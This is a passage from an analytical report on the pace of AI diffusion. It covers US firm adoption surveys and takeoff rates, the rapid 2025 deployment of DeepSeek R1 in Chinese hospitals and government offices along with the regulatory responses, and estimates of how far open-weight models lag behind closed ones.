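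The wording of the question probably helps explain why the surveys' results differ. The Bureau asks one general question and gives a few examples. The American executives saw a list of seven technologies, including robotics and autonomous vehicles, so a warehouse with robots and no chatbot could count as an adopter. Only 54% said that their firms used large language models, weighted by employment. Executives may also feel pressure to say that they use AI, and some people who answer the Bureau's survey do not know what their colleagues use. Only about 10% of businesses respond to the Bureau, and those that don't may differ from those that do.

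### Two changes to the Census question

When the US Census Bureau widened its question about AI use in November 2025 from producing goods or services to any business function, reported adoption rose from about 10% to 17%. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick, Blandin, Deming and two colleagues, St. Louis Fed, 2026) explains the jump. In the European Union, where the official survey lists eight technologies and asks about all purposes, 21% of the firms that use AI use it in production, compared with 35% for marketing and sales and 31% for organising their business.

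The change in the question affected some industries more than others. Allen's figures imply that adoption went from 4.7% to 12.2% in manufacturing and from 22.6% to 33.2% in professional services, such as law and consulting. A manufacturer that uses a chatbot for its advertising could truthfully have said no to the old question, but a law firm that uses one to draft documents could not, because those documents are its product.

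The old question came closer to measuring depth of use because the Bureau had worded it narrowly to capture significant uses of AI, but nobody can follow that series now.

The second change came from a White House executive order which, as Willison describes, led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" from 19 October 2026. The Bureau also gave new examples, such as "SI-powered forecasting or pricing". The first two results under the new wording were 24.2% and 25.0%, the second covering the two weeks to 1 November.

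The new results show no visible break like the one in 2025. Adoption had been rising by about half a point per survey, so they are 0.6 to 0.9 points below the earlier trend, but swings of that size had occurred before. The new name might have put some respondents off, and the longer list of examples might have reminded others of uses they had forgotten. Two results are too few to separate these effects, so the calculations below stop at 4 October.

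### How fast adoption is growing

In the logistic formula, r is the change in ln(s/(1 − s)) between any two dates, divided by the number of years between them. Here s is the share on each date.

*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that adoption under the old wording rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The log-odds of adoption rose from −3.26 to −2.20, a change of 1.06 over roughly 2.1 years, so r is about 0.5. Under the second wording, adoption rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in 0.88 years and the log-odds rose from −1.56 to −1.12, which again gives an r of about 0.5. Takeoff would last about 4.4 years in both cases. Ramp's figures, which rose by 12.1 points in the year to September 2026, give a similar r of 0.49.

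That is about three times as fast as electric motors spread through American factories. Larger workplaces went online faster in the 1990s, when takeoff lasted two or three years, but they reached the deeper stage of internet use that Forman and colleagues called enhancement a little more slowly.

Growth during 2026 was uneven. The table uses 12-week averages, which cover all six groups of businesses and smooth out some of the noise.

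| 12 weeks to | Average adoption | r since the previous period | Takeoff time at that r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2026 | 17.9% | – | – |
| 19 April 2026 | 18.9% | 0.30 | 7.3 years |
| 12 July 2026 | 20.8% | 0.51 | 4.3 years |
| 4 October 2026 | 23.3% | 0.64 | 3.4 years |

Adoption therefore accelerated more than a logistic curve allows. Each average is based on well over 100,000 answers, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the whole increase in r. Replacing the sample each year might have contributed, and one year of data is not enough to rule out a seasonal pattern.

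When calculated over short intervals, r is the ratio used in Young's test. That ratio cannot rise if adoption spreads by contagion at constant rates, so a rise from 0.30 to 0.64 does not fit that model. Firms with adoption thresholds could produce such a rise, as could AI products that improved quickly enough to attract many firms at once.

Adoption has grown unevenly, which is a reason not to extrapolate from one summer. Under the old wording, adoption rose from 3.7% to 5.4% by February 2024, when firms expected it to reach 6.6% by early autumn (Fortune, 2024). Allen's figures imply that it was only about 5.7% that September, but it grew by 68% over the following year.

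Apparent plateaus have been just as misleading. Willison recalls a chart from September 2025 in which adoption among large firms seemed to be falling. In *Business AI adoption flatlines*, Ramp reported no growth in November and asked whether a bubble was bursting. It linked the rise earlier in 2025 to a marked improvement in AI models and argued that the effect had worn off. If that is right, adoption rises in steps because firms respond to the same better models, not because they copy each other.

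Large firms seem to be moving faster than small ones. Willison's averages for firms with 250 or more employees rose from around 30% in early 2026 to 40.7% in October, which gives an r of about 0.7 and a takeoff time of just over three years. These firms employ more than half of the workers at American firms. Adoption was between 21% and 24% in the size groups below 50 employees.

If r stayed at 0.5, half of all American firms would use AI by about the end of 2028; at 0.64, they would reach that level around the middle of that year. The result depends only slightly on the assumption that every firm eventually adopts AI. The same Census figures give a takeoff time of 4.6 years if adoption levels off at 80%, and 5.3 years if it levels off at 60%. A lasting slowdown, like the one in the adoption of electric motors, would change the result more.

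Relying on the narrow question also left less time for oversight. Authorities who waited for the official figure to reach 10% would have started work in late 2025. Adoption had already reached 17% by the broader wording, leaving 3.1 years at r = 0.5 until half of all firms were using AI. The hypothetical authorities in the first section, who needed three and a quarter years, would have finished slightly too late. If the Bureau had asked the broader question from the start, it would probably have recorded 10% in the summer of 2024, more than a year earlier.

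Firms' own plans might give some warning. The Census Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, compared the answers with later use and found that adoption was at first slower than firms expected, then faster, and more recently close to their expectations. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 20 to 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By the start of November, 25% were using it, slightly more than firms had expected.

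### Leading and lagging industries

The same industries rank near the top in surveys of firms, surveys of workers and payment records. The first and last columns below come from Allen and the middle one from Ramp, which gives no separate figure for some industries.

| Industry | Firms using AI, end of 2025 | Businesses paying for AI, September 2026 | Workers using generative AI, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
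| Information | 37% | 80% | 70% |
| Professional services | 33% | – | 62% |
| Finance and insurance | 30% | 74% | 63% |
| Real estate | 24% | – | 58% |
| Wholesale trade | 13% | – | 48% |
| Manufacturing | 12% | 61% | 40% |
| Hotels and restaurants | 8% | 33% | 21% |

The ranking of industries by AI use has barely changed at the top. Information, which includes software and publishing, was already well ahead in autumn 2023, when 13.8% of its firms used AI to produce goods or services, compared with 3.8% of all firms, according to the Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023). The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) shows information first in the payment data since 2023, with finance close behind.

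Industries with lower adoption show some sign of catching up. The share of manufacturing workers who use generative AI rose by 58% in the year to November 2025, compared with about 30% in finance. But manufacturing started from a lower level, so the gap between the two stayed at roughly 23 or 24 percentage points. Both were near the steep middle of the adoption curve, with manufacturing about a year and a half behind. In Ramp's data for September 2026, adoption rose in a single month by 1.9 percentage points in construction and 1.6 in retail, while it was flat in information. Information has less room left to grow, so the other industries should now gain on it even if no industry's adoption speeds up.

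If all industries are following the same curve at r = 0.5, hotels and restaurants are a little under four years behind the information sector on the end-of-2025 figures, and just over four on the payment data. With computers, the gap between the first and last industries was a decade or more. Restaurant regulators can therefore expect some years to learn from the experience of software companies and banks, but far fewer than in the 1970s and 1980s.

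AI adoption has risen across industries simultaneously, which looks more like electrification than a cascade from one industry to the next. Every industry in the payment data has passed 30% adoption, and none seems to have stayed near zero until another reached a critical level. All gained access to the same chatbots at the same time. These broad categories could still hide local cascades, for instance among the suppliers of one large company.

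AI use in health care and social assistance is slightly above the national average in the Census data but well below it in Ramp's, possibly because clinics use AI features inside medical software, which Ramp's payment records would miss. Broad categories also hide differences within industries. Kent Applied found that nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient care.

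### Workers, computers and the internet

Individuals took up generative AI before most of their employers reported using it. In a quarterly survey run by Bick, Blandin and Deming, 40.7% of the American workforce used it for their jobs in November 2025, up from about 31% a year earlier, and about half of the population used it outside work. The Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) puts use at work higher, at about 55% in March 2026. The Bureau asked about 11 specific tasks, from writing to coding, which probably reminded people of uses they would otherwise have forgotten.

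*The rapid adoption of generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) compares the spread of generative AI with that of the internet and personal computers. Almost 40% of working-age Americans used generative AI, at work or at home, within two years of ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached about 20% two years after it opened fully to commercial traffic, and personal computers had reached about 20% three years after IBM launched its first one.

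Much of the difference comes from cost. A household in 1984 had to spend thousands of dollars on a computer, whereas in 2022 most people already owned a device that could access ChatGPT, and the basic version was free.

The adoption curve for workers differs in shape from the one for firms. If 1% of workers used generative AI at the start of 2023, r averaged about 2 until November 2024, then fell to 0.42 over the following year. We would expect a steep start and then a slowdown when a product becomes available to everyone at once and the most willing people try it immediately. The slowdown may not last, as Allen reports that use at work had its strongest growth since the survey began in the quarter to November 2025.

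Daily use is spreading more slowly. It rose from about 9% to 12% of the workforce in the same year, which gives an r of 0.31 and a takeoff time of about seven years. Email and online ordering differed in the same way in the 1990s, because trying a tool is easier than working differently every day.

### How deeply firms use AI

More than two thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI themselves in a typical week, but average use was only 1.5 hours. About nine in ten had seen no effect on employment or productivity so far, but on average they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. US employees asked the same question expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

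The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI had affected their employment, and Tabarrok compares the answers. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% of firms said AI had increased their total employment over the previous six months, and 2.6% said it had reduced it. Two years later, the figures were 2.3% and 2.0%, although the share of firms using AI had grown greatly. The rest reported no change.

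When the Bureau asked adopters what they had changed in order to use AI, 64% said they had changed nothing. Another 15% had trained staff and 15% had built new workflows, while just over 1% had hired someone with AI skills. The most common use of generative AI, cited by 85% of the firms that had it, was writing or editing documents and emails. Most adopters were at the same stage as the marketing department of the insurer in the first section, when a firm can switch the system off with almost no disruption.

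About a tenth of AI-using firms say that AI performs tasks an employee used to do. Of these firms, 7.1% say it has taken over a large number of tasks and 22% a moderate number. Two years earlier the figures were 2.4% and 13%, so the combined share has almost doubled. Firms in these two categories are the ones where AI is replacing old ways of working, but they make up only about one in 200 American businesses.

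*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* gives another reason to watch this group. Firms that used AI in more business functions, or had invested more in adapting their operations to it, were more likely to report job losses due to AI. After controlling for those two factors, the paper found no significant link between job losses and workers' use of AI in their own tasks. These results are correlations, and firms already planning to cut staff may have invested in AI for that purpose. Still, they suggest that regulators would learn more from counting the business functions in which a firm uses AI than from asking whether its employees use a chatbot.

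### Coding agents

Software developers had generative AI at work before ChatGPT existed. Okta, a company that manages employees' logins, dates the first mainstream success of generative AI in business to June 2022, when GitHub Copilot went on general sale. At first, Copilot suggested the next lines of code as a developer typed. A coding agent can be given a whole task, such as fixing a bug. It reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the program's tests and tries again if they fail, and the developer reviews the result.

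Deep use of AI is easier in software development than in an insurer's claims department. Developers' work is already text on a computer. Automated tests catch many mistakes within minutes, and developers keep earlier versions of their code, so they can undo a bad change. A software company also needs no new building or machinery to let an AI agent do more.

The information industry, which includes many of these companies, leads on every measure of adoption above. Tabarrok notes that in every other sector, at least 92% of firms report that AI left their employment unchanged, while in information the share is lower. The figures combine software companies with publishers and broadcasters, so the effect in software could be larger.

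Few firms use AI for coding so far. Only 13% of the firms that use generative AI cite coding as a use, or between 2 and 3% of all American firms, mainly because most businesses never write software. But a small share of firms spend far more on AI than the rest. In September 2026, the median Ramp customer that paid for AI spent $15.70 per employee per month, roughly the price of one cheap subscription. The median among the top 1% was $9,567.53, up from $8,568.17 in August. The September figure is about $115,000 per employee per year, as much as many firms pay a skilled worker.

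It is unclear how much of this money goes to coding agents. According to TechInformed, Ramp's measure of AI spending includes payments for direct access to models and for rented computing power, as well as coding-agent subscriptions. Some of the biggest spenders may be companies that build AI products and pay for the models their customers use. Ramp said in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* that the index would start to separate coding agents from other spending, and would focus on how intensively firms use AI rather than how many use it.

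How heavily firms use AI can change within weeks. Among Ramp customers whose model use the company can track in detail, the volume of text processed rose by 37% between late September and late October 2026, while spending rose by 9% because prices fell. A single month may be unusual, and these customers are heavier users than most. The share of all Ramp customers paying for AI rose by 0.6 percentage points in the latest month.

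Coding agents can also make firms depend on AI without adopting it. An insurer that has never bought an AI product, and would truthfully tell the Census Bureau that it doesn't use AI, may run claims software that its supplier now writes mostly with agents. If the agents tend to make a certain kind of security mistake, the insurer and every other customer of that supplier are exposed to it.

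## DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals, companies and government offices, 2025

Within about seven weeks, hundreds of companies, hospitals and government offices in China announced that they were using the same new model, DeepSeek's R1, while American firms have taken up generative AI over several years. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund in 2023, released R1 on 20 January 2025. The model reasons through a problem in writing before it answers. It came close to the best American models, and anyone could download and run it for free.

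### Seven weeks of announcements

The timing helped spread the news. CNBC reported in February 2025 that R1 set off a worldwide fall in technology shares on 27 January, just as millions of city workers were returning to their home towns for the Lunar New Year. After the holiday, eight carmakers, at least nine securities firms, three state-owned telecom operators and the phone maker Honor rushed to connect their products to DeepSeek. Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and Baidu offered the model through their cloud services.

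| Date in 2025 | Days after R1 | Who had announced |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | 19 | The three main telecom operators, several brokerages |
| 10 February | 21 | The first leading hospital, a district government in Shenzhen |
| 17 February | 28 | At least 20 car companies |
| 25 February | 36 | Over 90 hospitals |
| Early March | About 45 | 72 provincial and city governments, at least 300 hospitals |
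| May | 101–131 | Over 755 hospitals and clinics |

The industry ministry publicised the telecom operators' use of DeepSeek, according to Global Times' *Chinese telecoms, brokerages and carmakers adopt DeepSeek's AI model, showing rapid application* (2025). Shenzhen's Longgang district gave all its departments access, according to Global Times' *Local govt departments in China deploy DeepSeek models to aid govt work* (2025). China Daily's count of 20 car companies includes some that only planned to use DeepSeek. BMW joined them in late April for cars it sells in China, according to China Daily's *Chinese tech to aid global smart cars* (2025).

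China Brief's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* cites a Chinese think tank's count of 72 governments that had "fully deployed" the model. The uses it describes are narrower than that phrase suggests. Beijing's city government opened a 24-hour advice service for businesses filling in forms, and Guiyang used DeepSeek in a chatbot, a complaints hotline and an emergency dispatch system. The port of Ningbo-Zhoushan said within three weeks of the release that DeepSeek was helping its gates recognise cargo, vehicles and customs seals. R1 handles only text, so other software presumably read the camera images, and it is unclear how much DeepSeek contributed.

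### What the leading hospitals disclosed

Hospitals left the most detailed record. For *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (2025), researchers in Wuhan and Shenzhen searched the websites and official social media accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals on 20 May 2025 and again on 28 June. They counted a deployment only if the hospital clearly reported it and gave some information about its use, performance, risks or management. They excluded plans and training courses, and used the date of the first official announcement as the deployment date.

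The review found 58 deployments in 48 hospitals. The first was at the Third Affiliated Hospital of Sun Yat-sen University, on 10 February. A month later there were 37 deployments in 33 hospitals, according to the review's detailed results (its abstract gives 37 hospitals). A third of the country's leading hospitals had announced a deployment within a month of the first, and the next 15 took more than three months.

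Many of the intended uses could affect treatment. Hospitals said DeepSeek would help with diagnosis in 60% of deployments and recommend treatment or medication in 40%. Half of the deployments involved writing clinical documents, and nearly half involved booking appointments.

The researchers also searched for published studies that had tested DeepSeek on clinical cases, and found 27. The earliest appeared on 28 February, 18 days after the first deployment, but only two came out before April, and 20 came out after May. More than half of the deployments happened before 10 March, so the median study came at least 83 days after the median deployment. The real delay was longer, because the search stopped in June and publications kept increasing until November, according to a later review by Zhang and colleagues.

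None of the 27 studies tested a model that one of these hospitals had deployed. When the search ended, 138 days after the first deployment, the researchers had found no published study of any of the 58.

Journal publication accounts for part of the delay. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* (Lv, Li and Zhang, 2026) examined early hospital deployments using data collected by 20 March 2025. The article was submitted that April and published in June 2026, 15 months after data collection ended.

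The hospitals disclosed little about testing. They mentioned an assessment before use for only 21 of the 58 deployments (36%). They gave a result for 13 (22%) and named possible risks and countermeasures for five (9%). No hospital described its test data or method. Some may have run tests that they did not publish, although the earliest to deploy had only three weeks for testing.

Hospitals that published results reported 90 to 100% accuracy in diagnosis, whereas studies that compared DeepSeek's answers with a known correct diagnosis found 62 to 89%. The hospitals may have tested easier or narrower tasks, so the two ranges are not strictly comparable. The studies were also small, with a median of 21 cases. A model that gets 19 of 21 cases right scores 90%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 99%.

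### Why so many organisations moved at once

Free weights and low prices made many organisations readier to adopt DeepSeek, regardless of what others were doing. An analyst quoted by CNBC said that banks and hospitals in China face strict data rules, and that they can develop applications on their own premises with a model they can download. At least 37 of the 58 hospital deployments were private in this way. DeepSeek also advertised prices far below those of OpenAI, whose ChatGPT is not officially available in mainland China, and the national supercomputing network offered eligible users three months of free access.

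Existing suppliers also made adoption easier. A company that already rented computing power from Alibaba or Huawei could use R1 through the same account. Others bought an "all-in-one machine", a server with the model already installed. According to CAICT's *大模型一体机应用研究报告* (2025), a Chinese report on these machines, they spare the buyer the work of choosing hardware, testing compatibility and setting up software, which further lowers the threshold for adoption. Cloud and software companies that added DeepSeek to their existing products acted as the outside influence in the Bass equation.

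Political encouragement reached everyone at the same time. Gordon (2025) reports in *China tech firms like Alibaba and Lenovo are rallying on DeepSeek hype* that the Communist Party chief of Zhengzhou told city officials to study and master models such as DeepSeek. Xi Jinping met leading technology executives on 17 February. National leaders also urged local governments to speed up the use of AI in critical infrastructure, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025). After such messages, an official who adopted the model was unlikely to face blame for moving too soon.

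Publicity is the cause of adoption that most resembles contagion. The hospital review argues that social media pressured hospitals to adopt quickly so as not to look backward, and each new announcement would have added to that pressure. Suppliers also passed on the pressure. The Wire China describes how medical AI companies typically offer their services free to leading hospitals, then use those hospitals' names to win smaller ones that will pay. But this pressure rewards hospitals for announcing adoption, which is much easier than changing how they work.

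### From announcement to use

Demand for DeepSeek all-in-one machines was high in the spring of 2025 but fell from April, according to interviews with people in the trade that Zhao (2025) conducted in July for *The latest notes on DeepSeek's all-in-one machine*. State-owned companies had bought so eagerly that the price of one leading manufacturer's machine rose from 1.3 million to about 1.5 million yuan in two months. After demand fell, one salesman's enquiries dropped from hundreds a day to little more than ten. Only one leading vendor could point to a repeat sale, of two machines to a research institute.

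Many buyers apparently cared more about owning a machine than using it. Even the leading manufacturers sold supporting software with only 10 to 20% of their machines. A dealer who had sold 20 or 30 machines knew of one in real use, at a trading company with hundreds of shops. The company ran its own model on the machine to answer customers, and each employee could look after four or five shops instead of one or two. Zhao also reports that suppliers often announced an application worked with their machine about a month before it did.

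Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translated Zhao's article for ChinAI, summed up adoption in his title, *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*. The evidence comes largely from salespeople, several of them under false names, and covers one way of buying AI, leaving out organisations that used DeepSeek through a cloud service. Some machine sales also kept growing steadily, including those to insurers, to whom one vendor expected to sell 500 machines that year.

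Surveys of medical staff also show a gap between deployment and use. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) surveyed 571 people at 102 Chinese medical institutions for *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare*. About 43% (247 people) said their institution had deployed DeepSeek, but 450 respondents had never used it to write clinical documents, one of the most common uses that leading hospitals had announced. Even if the other 121 all worked at institutions with DeepSeek, they would be less than half of the 247 respondents who reported deployment. Liu and colleagues recruited respondents through professional networks and online platforms, so the sample may not represent Chinese hospitals as a whole.

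Old computer systems are one obstacle to deeper use. China Innovation Watch cites a survey in which 92.3% of hospitals had electronic medical records, but only 19.7% had integrated their data from start to finish. Huashan Hospital in Shanghai had 186 core systems on its internal network. A model that cannot read another department's test results can still draft a letter, but it can hardly take over a process that depends on those results. Zhao adds that a single machine may not serve enough users at once in a large hospital.

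Doctors' own use of AI has spread much further. *AI Adoption and Sentiment Among Chinese Physicians* analyses a 2025 survey of 5,000 physicians in which 91% had used AI and 60% used Chinese tools such as DeepSeek or ByteDance's Doubao. For 56%, the main purpose was to look up information. By July 2026 more than half of clinical professionals in China used AI in their daily work, according to an Elsevier report covered in Caixin's *Chinese Doctors Outpace Global Peers in AI Adoption Amid Trust Concerns* (2026). Doctors have therefore kept using AI, but these figures measure adoption, not depth of use. None of the surveys follows the same hospitals over time, so they can't show how many of the early deployments deepened.

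### Was it a cascade?

The announcements came fast enough for a cascade, but a cascade also needs adopters to bring in non-adopters, and the dates give little sign of that between industries. Telecom operators, brokerages, carmakers, a district government and a hospital all announced within a few days of each other in early February. As with electrification, such close timing suggests a common cause, in this case R1 and the government's enthusiasm.

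Within industries, imitation is more plausible. The carmaker Voyah announced that it had embedded DeepSeek one day after its rival Geely made the same announcement. Voyah could not have started and finished such a project in a day in response to Geely, but it could have moved up its press release. Hospitals adopted DeepSeek quickly in the first month and more slowly afterwards. That pattern would fit a common signal that moved every hospital already willing to adopt, but it would also fit hospitals copying one another until about half had adopted and no willing ones were left.

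The change in demand from April is better evidence against a cascade. A sales representative told Zhao that the first buyers' troubles had made new customers more cautious. If firms behave as they did in simulations by Almirall and colleagues, copying only peers that are visibly doing better, demand should stall in these conditions.

Most likely, a common shock lowered the threshold for adoption at many organizations at once, and imitation played a smaller part, mainly by influencing who announced what and when. If the government had barred hospitals from using R1, carmakers and brokerages would probably still have adopted it on much the same dates. A ban on the leading hospitals alone might have slowed adoption at smaller ones, because suppliers would have lost their showcase customers.

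A common shock, unlike a cascade from industry to industry, gives overseers no early industry to learn from. A health official who began to prepare when the telecom operators made their announcement would have had two days before the first leading hospital made its own.

### How authorities responded

Governments abroad acted first, mostly over privacy and security. The Italian Data Protection Authority wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January, eight days after R1's release, and gave it 20 days to explain what personal data it collected. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, as it announced in *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks DeepSeek* (2025).

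| Where | Measure | Date | Days after R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Order to stop processing users' data | 30 January 2025 | 10 |
| Australia | Ban on government systems and devices | 4 February 2025 | 15 |
| South Korea | App withdrawn from app stores | 15 February 2025 | 26 |
| Hunan province, China | Ban on AI-generated prescriptions | 25 February 2025 | 36 |
| China | Guidelines for government offices | 10 October 2025 | 263 |
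| China | Clinical validation before AI assists diagnosis | August 2026 | About 570 |

Italy and Australia could act within days because they already had the legal tools. Italy used data protection law, and Australia used a type of security direction that it had also used to restrict TikTok in 2023, according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*. In South Korea, DeepSeek itself suspended downloads while it worked with the privacy regulator, according to the Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). Downloads resumed 72 days later, on 28 April, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension* (2025).

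The Italian and South Korean measures covered DeepSeek's own chatbot service and the data it collected. They did not cover companies that had downloaded the weights and ran them on their own servers, as most of the Chinese hospitals that gave details did.

The quickest response in China came from Hunan's health authorities, who banned online healthcare providers from using AI to generate prescriptions (Radio Free Asia, *Officials in China's Hunan ban online doctors from using AI prescriptions*, 2025). They announced the ban 15 days after the first leading hospital deployed DeepSeek. It applied only to prescriptions in one province and did not cover diagnosis.

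China's 2023 national rules for generative AI mainly bind the companies that provide models and place few duties on hospitals that deploy them, according to the hospital review. Doctors and lawyers tried to make up for these limits. In a commentary in the medical journal JAMA, Chinese researchers called the spread of DeepSeek in hospitals "too fast, too soon". One of their concerns, reported in Shen's *DeepSeek's AI in hospitals is 'too fast, too soon'*, was that running the model on site makes each hospital responsible for its own security, which many are poorly equipped to handle. Experts from nearly 30 Chinese institutions published voluntary guidance on assessment before deployment and monitoring afterwards, in Cao, Wang and colleagues' *Expert consensus on the deployment of DeepSeek in medical institutions* (2025).

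Government offices received national guidance in October, seven months after the think tank counted 72 local governments using DeepSeek. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued jointly with the state planning commission, say that counties and lower levels of government should in principle use the models of the government above them rather than build their own. They require warnings about the models' limitations and checks on model output that reaches the public. They also caution against "digital formalism", including the blind pursuit of technological leadership and forced or ineffective use, so the central authorities evidently thought some offices were adopting AI for show.

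On 4 November 2025 China's National Health Commission and four other bodies released a plan to give nearly all community and village clinics AI assistance with diagnosis and treatment by 2030, according to Xinhua's *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health sector* (2025). Testing requirements seem to have come only the following summer. In mid-August 2026, ITA's *Newsletter Healthcare* (2026), a news digest from the Italian trade agency's Beijing office, reported that new Chinese rules required rigorous clinical validation before an AI system may assist with diagnosis, and required ethics committees to review software updates. The digest is a brief, second-hand account and does not explain how the rules treat systems already in use.

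If it is right, the requirement came 18 months after the first leading hospital deployed the model, and 17 months after a third of leading hospitals had announced deployments. That is late given how many hospitals had adopted the model, but the delay may matter less where staff rarely use it, because those hospitals can suspend it for testing with almost no disruption.

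## Open-weight models catching up with the leading closed models

Italy's order against DeepSeek could not affect the companies and hospitals that had already downloaded R1. Closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, are easier to control because customers can use them only through servers that the developer manages or approves. The developer of a closed model can detect misuse, improve safeguards, restrict users and withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic launched two Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, then suspended access to them and later restored it.

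A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor, restrict or withdraw it. Users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private computers. While only closed models have a dangerous capability, a government can have it tested, restricted or withdrawn by dealing with a handful of firms. That no longer works once an open-weight model has the same capability.

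### Turning a gap in scores into months

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure how far open-weight models lag on a given day, Epoch finds the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag is the time since that date, and Epoch averages it over many days.

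Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. Going by these three scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was better than GPT-5 but still behind Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out five months earlier.

Epoch uses a more lenient rule because the scores are uncertain. It recalculates the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts the open model as caught up if it scores higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Kimi K2.6 beat Gemini 3 Pro that often, its lag would be measured from the release of a later, better model and would be shorter.

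By this rule, open-weight models were on average three months behind from January 2023 to October 2025, and four months behind from January to May 2026. Requiring a strictly higher score raises the 2026 figure to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Four months is therefore at the low end of the range the data support.

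In August 2025 Epoch AI also looked at models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500. The best of them matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. Someone with such a card can run the model at home instead of through a cloud company that might notice how it is being used.

Other researchers have measured the gap more recently, or for particular skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from the research group METR on the length of tasks AI models can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on an index of general ability.

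| Period | Ability compared | Source | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023–October 2025 | General | Epoch AI | 3 months |
| August 2025 | General, on one gaming card | Epoch AI | 6–12 months |
| January–May 2026 | General | Epoch AI | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| July 2026 | Cybersecurity | AISI | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Length of tasks | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
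| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | Barry | 6–7 months |
| 3 December 2026 | General | Raschka | 3 months |

These figures show no clear trend. Epoch's average rose slightly, while AISI found that the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. The lag also depends on the date of measurement, because it grows by a day every day until the next open release. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind by 3 December. The hypothetical authorities in the first section, who needed six months to notice a fault, would use up most of these gaps before they began to evaluate it.

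### Why the true gap is probably larger

Open-weight models tend to trail closed models by more on private benchmarks than on public ones. Epoch AI suggests that their developers optimise more aggressively for the public tests, which would make the published gap too small. The gap may also be larger on longer tasks. In AISI's tests, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did as well on narrow cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it had fewer such simulations.

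The gap is even wider if unreleased models are counted. Epoch's index includes only models with enough public benchmark results, and companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and an open-weight model matches it in September. The published lag would be four months, even though the company had the capability for eight. Overseers can use the extra four months only if the company tells them what the model can do.

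### Falling costs and the leaders' advantage

Better chips and algorithms make it cheaper every year to train a model to a given level. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) gives two examples. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. In both cases the cost fell by more than a factor of three per year.

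Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of the falling cost of training a model to a given level of performance. The *access effect* is that more developers can afford to reach that level. The *performance effect* is that the same budget buys a better model each year, so the largest spenders usually reach new capabilities first.

Suppose the cost falls by a factor of three every year, and a leading company spends $900 million on the first model with a certain capability. A developer with a smaller budget has to wait

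waiting time = ln(first cost/budget)/ln 3

If the cost of building a given model falls threefold each year, a company with $100 million can match a leader's $900 million model after ln 9/ln 3 = 2 years, and a university group with $1 million can match it after about 6.2 years. By the time the smaller company matches that model, the leader can spend $900 million on one that would have cost $8.1 billion at the start, so the leader is still two years ahead. If costs fell tenfold each year instead, the smaller company would wait just under a year.

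In Pilz and colleagues' basic model, as in this example, developers use only models they have trained themselves. If the smaller company publishes its weights, the university group gets the capability after two years instead of six, and so does everyone else. How long a capability stays scarce therefore depends mainly on the best-funded developer that is willing to publish its weights.

A developer catching up with the leader may need much less computing power than the leader did. By Epoch's rough estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later. Some developers also train their models on a leading model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic reports large-scale attempts to do this with Claude.

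### Adaptation buffers

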